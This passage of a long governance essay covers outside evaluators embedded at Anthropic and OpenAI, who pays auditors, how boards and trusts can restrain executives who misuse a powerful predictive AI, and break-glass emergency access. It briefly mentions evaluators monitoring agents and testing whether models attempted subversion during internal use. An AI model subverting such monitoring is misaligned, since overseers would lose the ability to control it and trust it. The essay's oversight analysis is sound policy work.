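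Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

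OpenAI's earlier contracts with outside assessors were stricter. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts that class an assessor's own work on an unreleased model as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. Under such a contract, an auditor who found a custodian's executives misusing a secret predictor would need the custodian's consent to publish the finding.

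Companies can redact much of a study even when evaluators keep control of its conclusions. On 5 November METR published a study, separate from the embedding, which found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his reasons: the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers cannot verify them.

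The terms for METR's embedded team are better. Anthropic may remove only certain categories, such as customer data, some details of model architecture and material protected by legal privilege. METR may publicly describe what Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removals. Legal privilege could still be a serious gap in a misuse case, because a company that suspects one of its executives would normally ask lawyers to investigate and could then claim that their findings are privileged.

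### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine OpenAI's monitoring and its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for weaknesses in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

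Apollo's task comes closest to auditing use. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). One of the four claims they will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. They will probably read records of staff working with the models, but they will be looking for misbehaviour by the models rather than by staff. If a model obediently helped an employee trade on a secret, the session would count as evidence that the model was behaving well.

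OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request redactions because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that.

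Mother Jones reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo speaks to and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. A researcher could hardly expose a director through these interviews, because the company picks the interviewees and decides whether to confirm what they said.

| Arrangement | Size and length | Contact with staff | Does it cover what people ask? |
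|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood after Hugging Face | Three researchers, six days | On-site visits | No, it covered the agents' conduct |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Two researchers, three weeks | Some technical staff, with escorts | No, it tested the monitoring of agents |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Funding planned for five years | Details unsettled at the announcement | No, it covers models and safeguards |
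| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic encourages staff to talk | Possibly, since it covers safety practices |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Partly, but only to find misbehaving models |

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so later ones may go further.

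### The auditor as a new insider

An external auditor with wide access becomes another insider. A researcher sees his own twenty questions a day, while an auditor who can search the full record sees all 4,000 and their answers, including discoveries that would move share prices and information that would help someone make a weapon.

Governments usually require auditors who see secret material to hold security clearances, which involve the same background checks that nuclear staff undergo. This gives whoever grants the clearances a veto over the audit. In 2006 the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility had to close an inquiry into department lawyers who had approved the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, because President George W. Bush refused its investigators the clearances they needed. The department reopened the inquiry the next year, after investigators received them.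 To prevent this kind of obstruction, a custodian should not be able to reject individual members of an auditor's staff.

Gomez and colleagues list other ways to limit the danger, including tiers of access, sealed "clean rooms" for reading, and limits on how long and how fast an auditor can read. Reading on site makes leaks harder, but an escort learns which records interest the auditor, so any escort should come from a keyholder institution. The auditor could read the sensitive text on a sealed machine in the custodian's building. She could keep her notes, without the hazardous details, on her own equipment, because the CIA searched computers that Senate investigators were using to review its records.

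Software could also read the record and show the auditor only a summary. Anthropic has described such a tool, called Clio, which uses an AI model to group customers' conversations and describe each group, so analysts need not read them. Clio drops groups below a minimum size to protect privacy. Such a tool would help an auditor learn what a custodian's staff mostly do, but it would hide five improper questions among 10,000.

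To find misuse, the auditor needs a program that picks out the rare improper questions. If it caught 80 percent of improper questions and wrongly flagged 1 percent of proper ones, it would flag about 104 of the 10,000 entries, four of them improper. She would see far fewer hazardous answers than in a 5 percent sample and would almost certainly catch at least one improper question, if the program's misses are independent. Greenblatt's experience suggests that today's agents may not be that accurate. The auditor also has to supply or inspect the program, because a custodian could train its own model to overlook the directors.

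Extending the staff trading ban to auditors would not stop a consulting firm from using what its evaluators learn to advise a drug company, since that involves no share trading. Barring evaluators from working for a competitor, as the AI companies have discussed, reduces that risk but makes evaluators more dependent on one client.

### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself thinks this is the wrong arrangement. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money in the long term, as it proposed in June.

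On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. Evaluators should not belong to a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems not to meet the second condition, because in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its people to use Claude.

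*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, in The Straits Times, reports that METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Goodfire is also in a delicate position because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire declined.

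OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, and never makes payment depend on the result. This prevents it from paying for a favorable result, but assessors still hope for another contract. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

The best evidence that it matters who pays an auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there hired and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment on 473 plants. For a random half, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had others recheck some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These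 auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the common fund. Auditors of a predictor would also be harder to check, because measuring a chimney again is simpler than reassessing a researcher's motives. But a custodian could adopt all the changes together, with a regulator or a group of keyholders assigning the auditor and a second firm rereading part of her sample. Anthropic has proposed similar legislation. According to The Decoder, it would require the largest developers to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one.

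### Audits without legal force

Independent evaluation is one of four measures in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September 2026. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding", and it doesn't specify how evaluators should work. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, so a company can apparently meet those commitments without letting anyone audit its executives' use of its models.

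In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Two bills followed in 2025. SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state, which would take complaints about their misconduct. The 2025 bills might produce better auditors, but they wouldn't by themselves give auditors access to a company's internal usage records.

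The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that their risk management works. Gomez and colleagues note that the code doesn't specify who does the auditing. A company could use its own internal auditors, who know the systems but report to the board they might need to investigate.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law in November with five principles, including one on testing and auditing and another on embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but doubts audits would have any force, because a company can satisfy the law with one set of documents and run its business by another. He accuses Anthropic of doing this in California. He also thinks the promise of employee-like access has partly failed because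 the companies have intellectual property to hide.

A law aimed at misuse by insiders would need to give the auditor a right to the whole usage record, including the executives' entries, and penalize withholding it. Bank examiners can demand a bank's books even if its chief executive objects, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI wrote or negotiated every term under which their evaluators now work.

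## Whether boards and trusts can restrain executives

An auditor who finds that a chief executive has misused the system may be able to publish the finding but can't dismiss him. That power belongs to an oversight board, which has formal authority to question, direct or remove the custodian's executives. In an ordinary company, this is the board of directors, which shareholders elect. At OpenAI a charitable foundation chooses the directors, and at Anthropic a trust chooses most of them, because both companies wanted someone other than investors to have final authority.

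### What a board needs

An executive who controls the system can ignore a board that has only a legal right to dismiss him. To restrain him, a board needs:

- information about the system's use that does not come from him
- the power to remove him
- protection against removal by him or his allies
- staff and money of its own
- control of something he can't take away, such as a key to the model's weights, the computers it runs on, or the cash

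Boards usually have the power to dismiss a chief executive but lack the technical control to revoke that person's access to the AI. If the engineers are still loyal to the former chief executive, the board may not know which access controls exist.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI. Its directors owed a duty to the nonprofit's mission and none to investors, who could not vote them out. Three of the six directors were OpenAI executives: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Three other directors had left that year, and the remaining directors had not agreed on replacements.

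The outsiders depended heavily on Altman for information. Toner later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times misinformed it about the company's safety processes. That autumn Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. In a 2025 deposition he said most of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had relied on second-hand accounts. He sent the memo to the three outsiders as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

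On Thursday 16 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman told Murati that she would become interim chief executive. At noon on Friday they dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, learned of this only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers followed him.

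On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety and called it a breakdown in communication. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal was now in doubt.

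Altman came back to the office on Sunday to negotiate, wearing a visitor's badge. Murati was by then trying to reinstate him. The board refused, and that night it replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday employees published a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever, who wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

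Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman temporarily gave up his seat and accepted an outside investigation. In March 2024 the new board published a short summary of the law firm WilmerHale's findings, according to which Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board that month. OpenAI did not release the full report.

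The OpenAI board's vote to remove Sam Altman remained legally valid, but the board lost because it controlled little that anyone needed. OpenAI's value lay mostly in people who knew how to build the next model. Microsoft owned the computers and held a licence to the existing models, so it could have continued the work under another name. "We are below them, above them, around them," Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that week. An employee who left alone would have risked their career and shares, but Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff removed much of that risk and made their threat to leave together believable.

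The directors also made avoidable mistakes. They gave the staff no reasons for firing Altman, so the staff heard mostly his side. They had not prepared Microsoft, their largest partner, or secured a successor who would stay loyal to them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes Altman's return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable equity. Better preparation might have weakened each of these pressures, but the board would still have had no computers of its own.

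A scientific predictor could change the balance of power between a board and its chief executive. If a custodian's value lies in a finished model and the board controls the weights, staff who quit can't take that value with them. If the chief executive controls the weights, the board is worse off than OpenAI's was, because the executive no longer needs to persuade 700 people to follow. As AI takes over more of the research, the balance depends less on the staff and more on who holds the weights.

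### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring under which its nonprofit would have given up control of the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to stop it. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talking to both.

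The restructuring OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

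The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change, subject to conditions. Delaware's conditions are more detailed. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards, and it can halt a model's release even when the release is allowed under the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. The foundation had a year to appoint at least one more director who does not sit on the company's board. The company must also notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

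Kolter's separate seat was necessary because the two boards had almost the same members, including Altman. A foundation whose directors also sit on the company's board can hardly supervise it from outside. Unlike the board of 2023, the foundation has its own money, but nearly all of it is in OpenAI shares. If its directors stopped a profitable misuse of the company's models, they would reduce the value of the foundation's endowment.

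The power to halt a release does little to restrain a custodian whose system is used only by insiders, because there is no release to halt. The committee could still demand safeguards on internal use, but only if it knew about that use. The 2023 board learned of a public product from Twitter, and it would not have learned of an internal model's misuse that way.

The conditions last only as long as the attorneys general insist on them. One interviewee told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

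### Anthropic's trust and its founders

TIME reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Brian Israel, spent the weekend of the OpenAI crisis assuring investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic while it was designing its trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that stability was a key aim for the company, but agreed that one could imagine a repeat.

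Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. The trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The stock gives the trust no share of the profits and no vote on other matters.

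Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article published four days before the filing, put the trust's share at four of seven board seats and called the trust opaque because its terms were secret. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. But the trust could elect four directors who would dismiss the chief executive, since a board normally has that power. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the same indirect route.

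A trust that can remove a chief executive only through the directors it appoints may fail even when each of them is likely to vote for dismissal. Suppose the trust appoints four of seven directors, the other three support the chief executive, and each of the four independently votes to dismiss him with probability 0.8. The probability that all four do so, as a majority requires, is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. If the trust appointed five of the seven and needed any four of their votes, the probability would be 74 percent. The trust can replace a director who votes against dismissal and try again, but by then the chief executive will know that it wants him removed.

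A vacant seat makes it even harder for a trust to restrain executives. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, a pseudonym, 2026), the board had only three directors from the trust in early October, because one had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. That left the board split three to three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably would have one in a vote on his own dismissal. But in a vote on whether executives should have unmonitored access to a model, the trust's directors could have voted together and still lost, unless the tie-break rule treated that as a conflict too.

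Seven Anthropic co-founders are members of Founder LLC, which holds a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The share gains votes when Anthropic issues more ordinary shares, so new investors can't dilute it. Together, the trust and the founders can elect every director without public investors' votes.

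No single founder has this power. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that each has one vote inside Founder LLC, and any four of the seven can direct the share. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, would need two other founders' votes. If the founders can't reach a majority, the vote generally follows the ordinary shareholders' vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this with SpaceX, where a recent share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk alone.

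This makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which excuse such companies from several requirements for independent directors. According to Financial Express, Anthropic plans to use the exemption to let people who are not independent sit on the committee that nominates directors. Its audit and pay committees have only independent members. This is a narrow use of the exemption, but a nominating committee usually proposes board candidates and reviews the rules the board works under, so it's an awkward place to have executives.

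Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes how the founders would lose the share that gives them control. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, another 450 days must pass before Anthropic takes the share back without payment. At least five of the seven founders would have to become ineligible, and the share would last about a year and a half after that. The trust would keep its board seats, and ordinary shareholders would elect the remaining directors.

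The most important question about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is who can overrule it, because a body can only advise people who have the power to abolish it. Lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could change it. They called this a failsafe against the trustees and said the required supermajority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the failsafe might let stockholders overrule the trust on anything important. When loops read the company's charter in October, it contained no such override, so the mechanism had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

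The public offering changed who holds the votes. In Mowshowitz's reading (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive shares that vote only on a few matters, probably including whether to overrule the trust. Executives whom the trust is supposed to restrain therefore hold part of the power to override it, but they need the employees' support. The employees could refuse, which would be a real check on a founder with a bad reason.

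OpenAI's experience shows how Anthropic's employees might behave. More than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff backed a popular chief executive within three days, with their own shares at stake and without knowing the evidence against him. They had to threaten to resign, but a similar campaign at Anthropic might succeed by a lawful vote. The trust would still lose, though with less chaos and less notice from customers.

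Critics also doubt that the trust picks directors who would look for misuse. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles a body for good corporate governance more than one for AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF* calls the trust and the board weak and opaque. The three directors in October were Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. They know how to run large organisations, but a drug company's chief executive would have a conflict of interest on the board of a scientific predictor's custodian, since his company could profit from the predictor's answers before anyone else saw them. The custodian would have to keep those answers from him or choose someone else.

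According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust's directors can step in. A custodian's board would want similar notice about copies of the weights. But the notice comes from the company, and a leader who wanted to make a secret copy would be unlikely to send it. METR's team inside Anthropic might be a better source of information, if the trustees talk to it without management present.

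### Google, DeepMind and LawZero

Google tried a weaker check in 2019. On 26 March it announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on AI ethics, with four meetings planned for the year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

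The council had no formal power, so even if it had run for a year without trouble, it would have shown little about restraining executives. Its end does show how easily a company can dissolve a body it created by announcement. As at OpenAI, the pressure came from staff, but this time they opposed management's choice.

When Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, the founders secured a promise of an ethics board, whose members Google never disclosed. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report in May 2021, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more autonomy, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. They argued that a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks and in 2023 merged DeepMind with its own AI laboratory. DeepMind had little to bargain with because Google already owned the research and paid the salaries. A custodian that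 wants its system under independent control has to settle the terms before it takes an investor's money.

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is in a better position to do this because it is still developing its scientific predictor. Its board, appointed in January 2026, is chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, and includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Cuéllar joined Anthropic's trust the same month. He may bring useful experience from one to the other, but people in a small, trusted circle tend to share assumptions and may have friends in common.

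LawZero has no shareholders who would gain from misuse, which removes one source of the pressure that OpenAI's board faced. But it depends on donors and on Bengio's reputation, and a board that dismissed him might lose both. Dismissing him could therefore harm the organization, as dismissing Altman could have harmed OpenAI. Nobody can tell how LawZero's directors would behave until it has a working system that someone wants to misuse.

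| Body | Information of its own | Power to remove the chief executive | Protection from removal | Staff and money | Something he can't take away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Some, from two executives | Yes | On paper | Little | No, Microsoft had the computers |
| OpenAI's foundation, from 2025 | Some, through Kolter | Through the directors | Strong, but Altman is an insider on it | Money, mostly in OpenAI shares | Votes, not the weights |
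| Anthropic's trust | Notice of some actions | Through four directors | Founders and employees can overrule it | Unclear | Votes, not the weights |
| Google's council, 2019 | No | No | No | No | No |
| LawZero's board | Untested | Yes, as in most nonprofits | Untested | Depends on donors | Possible, since the system is unfinished |

### Whether slow pressure is enough

Boards and the law behind them have changed what powerful executives do, usually over months. The clearest case is OpenAI's reversal in May 2025. Its leaders wanted to end the nonprofit's control and had the support of staff and investors, but they gave way to two state attorneys general who could take them to court. The attorneys general didn't need access to OpenAI's models, because the company could not complete a legal restructuring in secret.

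A founder's voting majority is not always decisive either. Adam Neumann controlled most of the votes at the office-rental company WeWork in September 2019, when it was running out of cash and investors had balked at its planned share sale. Directors and his largest investor, SoftBank, pressed him to resign, and he stepped down as chief executive that month. They succeeded because WeWork needed their money. Anthropic would be harder to pressure this way because, by Mowshowitz's account, it has $131 billion on hand.

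Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, shows that a board can restrain a parent company for years and still lose power. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, a binding contract created an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2022 the board, which had its own lawyers, sued Unilever over the sale of Ben & Jerry's business in Israel, and the two sides settled. But after Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025, the new parent company, which owned the factories, introduced term limits and other conditions that disqualified the board's long-serving chair.

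All these disputes concerned something outsiders could see, such as a merger, a share sale or a falling bank balance. Misuse of a scientific predictor may not produce any such sign. If a board met every 90 days and always caught misuse at its next meeting, misuse that began on a random day would still continue for 45 days on average. That delay is tolerable if an executive is slowly steering discoveries to a friend's company, but the board would be too late to stop one who needs a single answer, which takes 90 seconds.

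An executive facing dismissal could use the system in his dispute with the board. He could ask which directors are likely to vote against him, what would change their minds, and how a court would rule on his dismissal. The board would be negotiating with someone who had better forecasts than its own lawyers. He could also doctor the system's answers to the directors' questions, and a board without its own technical staff might not find out. Even after dismissing him, the directors could not be sure that he had no copy of the weights.

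This argument assumes a more capable system than any board has yet had to deal with, and it can be overstated. An executive with excellent forecasts still depends on a bank account, a passport and colleagues, and a court can order his arrest. A dismissed chief executive who ran a stolen model would also need a large computer and people willing to operate it. The danger is greatest if the board never learns that it has a reason to remove him. A board that can't inspect the system therefore has roughly the power of an ordinary company board, which handles scandals well but is bad at dealing with what executives keep secret.

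### Repairs

The most direct repair is to give part of the key that decrypts the weights to directors whom the chief executive did not choose, under the kind of quorum already described for keyholders. The machines could also require the board's approval each month before loading the model again. If the board dismissed the chief executive, it could withhold approval until his successor had taken over, so the system would stay shut even if staff left for a rival.

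Running the system should require the board's part of the key, but that part should never be enough on its own. Otherwise the directors could run the system for themselves and would face the same temptations as the executives. They would also need their own engineer to check what they were approving, since a doctored screen could fool them as one fooled Bybit's signers. A key is also of little use if a partner already has a copy of the weights. Microsoft's licence would have undermined any key that OpenAI's directors held in 2023, so a custodian should refuse to license the weights to its investors or its cloud provider.

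The board also needs its own reader of the usage record, someone who sees the executives' entries and reports only to the directors. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American law has required the audit committee of a listed company to appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor. The committee can also hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. A board committee overseeing usage could have the same rights. If its budget were fixed several years ahead, it would not have to ask the chief executive for money while investigating him.

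Someone to read the company's records for them would have helped OpenAI's directors more than extra voting power. They relied on a memo by one executive that drew on screenshots from another, and both executives later signed the letter demanding that the board resign. With records that nobody inside the company could disown, the directors could have published their reasons for firing Sam Altman on the first day, or perhaps found that the accusations were weaker than they thought.

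Rules that protect directors from dismissal are easier to write than to make effective. Under Delaware law, shareholders can normally remove directors without giving a reason. If a company staggers its directors' terms, so that only some face election each year, shareholders generally need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. A custodian could stagger its directors' terms, define cause narrowly (misuse, fraud, incapacity or neglect) and name a court that can reinstate a director quickly. The American officials who lost their oversight posts in 2025 had statutory protection, but it helped them little without prompt reinstatement. Tenure also protects a director who is lazy or has become too friendly with management, which is a reason to use long single terms instead of permanent seats.

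A board is harder to capture when outside bodies appoint its directors. A national science academy, a regulator, a university and a foreign partner could each name one, so that none of them names a majority. Such a board would be slower and more quarrelsome than one a founder picked, and some members would know little about the system when they joined. It might also suffer from its appointers' politics. A government that could name most of the directors could easily take over the custodian, so executives' fear of outside control is not entirely self-serving.

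None of this deals fully with a mass walkout. A custodian can't forbid its staff to leave, and an agreement with a rival not to hire them could break competition law. The custodian can make a walkout less attractive by ensuring that employees' pay does not collapse when a leader goes, and by having its cloud provider promise to serve whomever the board appoints. Each year it can also name a deputy who has agreed in writing to take over. The deputy might still change sides, as Murati did, but the directors would at least have asked for a commitment before a crisis.

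## Emergency access that skips the normal approvals

Colleagues, outside keyholders and directors take time to approve a request, and occasionally people will die while the custodian waits. A custodian therefore needs break-glass access, which is emergency access that skips some normal approvals but triggers an alarm and a later review. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass; anyone can break the glass, but others will notice. Hospitals, the FBI and the US nuclear forces have had emergency routes, and people tend to start using such routes when there is no emergency.

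### A question at two in the morning

Suppose a new strain of influenza is spreading through a city and cases double every day. At two in the morning, the health ministry asks the custodian which of three stockpiled drugs will probably still work. The answer depends on the mutations that help the virus resist treatment, so the guardrail blocks the question. Two virologists must agree before an engineer can raise the threshold, and one of the virologists is on a flight until nine.

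Cases that double every day grow by a factor of 2^(7/24), or about 1.22, in seven hours. If the right drug would curb the spread as soon as doctors used it, waiting until nine would make the outbreak about 22 percent larger. For a disease that doubles every two weeks, the same wait would add about 1.5 percent, which hardly justifies skipping a safeguard.

A longer list of approvers would reduce the number of nights when the custodian can't reach two of them. If each virologist answers the telephone at night with probability 0.6, independently of the others, a fixed pair will both answer 36 percent of the time, while at least two of five will answer 91 percent of the time. If each virologist also has an independent 1 percent chance of being corruptible, the longer list raises the chance of a corruptible pair from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000. Letting any one of the five approve access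 alone would raise the risk to about 5 percent, so emergency rules should allow a substitute for a missing approver but still require two approvals.

Having no emergency route is also dangerous. On 4 October 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. The failure also disabled the tools engineers would have used to repair it remotely, and the company later said its protections against intruders had slowed the engineers it sent to the sites.

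### Designing the route

The custodian should define an emergency in writing before one happens. A reasonable definition is that people will probably die or be seriously injured before the normal approvers can respond, and that the predictor's answer could prevent some of those deaths or injuries. Losing money or missing a deadline doesn't qualify.

Only a few trained people on a published rota should be able to declare an emergency, and none of them should be able to declare one for their own question. In the influenza case, the virologist who can be reached approves the exact wording of the question. A duty officer who doesn't report to her then calls the ministry back on a number already on file, in case the caller was an impostor, before declaring the emergency.

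| Action | During an emergency |
|---|---|
| Asking the blocked question | The virologist and the duty officer can allow it |
| Raising the guardrail's threshold | Only for that question, on one offline machine |
| Releasing the answer | Only to named recipients, after the virologist has read it |
| Copying the weights | Never without the full quorum |
| Switching off the usage record or the alarm | Never |
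| Changing who may declare an emergency | Never |

The last three actions would not get the ministry its answer sooner, and they are the ones a thief or a dishonest director would most want. The custodian can avoid having to copy the weights at night by loading them onto a sealed machine in advance, with the full quorum's approval.

When someone declares an emergency, the machine should alert people outside that person's chain of command before it displays an answer. Recipients could include a keyholder institution, the external auditor and the person who reads the usage record for the board. The alert should give the name of the person who declared the emergency and their reason, but leave out the dangerous details. Any recipient should be able to stop the session.

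Access should end when the ministry has its answer, or after four hours at most, and someone new should have to approve any extension. The machine itself has to enforce the time limit, so that the permission can't stay active as Ronin's did.

Reviewers who took no part in the decision to use emergency access, most of them from outside the custodian, should rule on it within three days. If they miss the deadline, the use should count as rejected, and whoever declared the emergency should lose emergency rights until the reviewers rule. Otherwise an executive could avoid an unfavourable ruling by keeping the reviewers busy. The recent paper *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* similarly combines a compulsory reason, automatic logging and later review in its design for emergency access to health records.

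Reviewers should judge what the declarer knew at the time, since an honest alarm can turn out to be false. Fear of being logged can also deter legitimate access. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to patient records, cites two Norwegian surveys in which 5 percent and 15 percent of respondents said they had avoided reading records they should have read because the system would log it.

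If the reviewers reject a use, the custodian can seal the answer, tell the recipients to delete their copies and forbid anyone who read it to publish, patent or trade on it, but it can't make them forget it. Answers that doctors are already using need an exception, because withdrawing a drug that works would make patients suffer for the custodian's mistake.

Cloud-computing companies recommend a similar arrangement in case customers lock themselves out of their own systems. Microsoft advises them to keep at least two emergency administrator accounts that belong to no individual, store the passwords or security keys in separate safe places, raise an alert at every sign-in and test the accounts every 90 days. Because the accounts belong to no individual, the usage record wouldn't show who had used them, so the custodian would need two people to open the safe and sign for what they took.

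### How hospitals use their overrides

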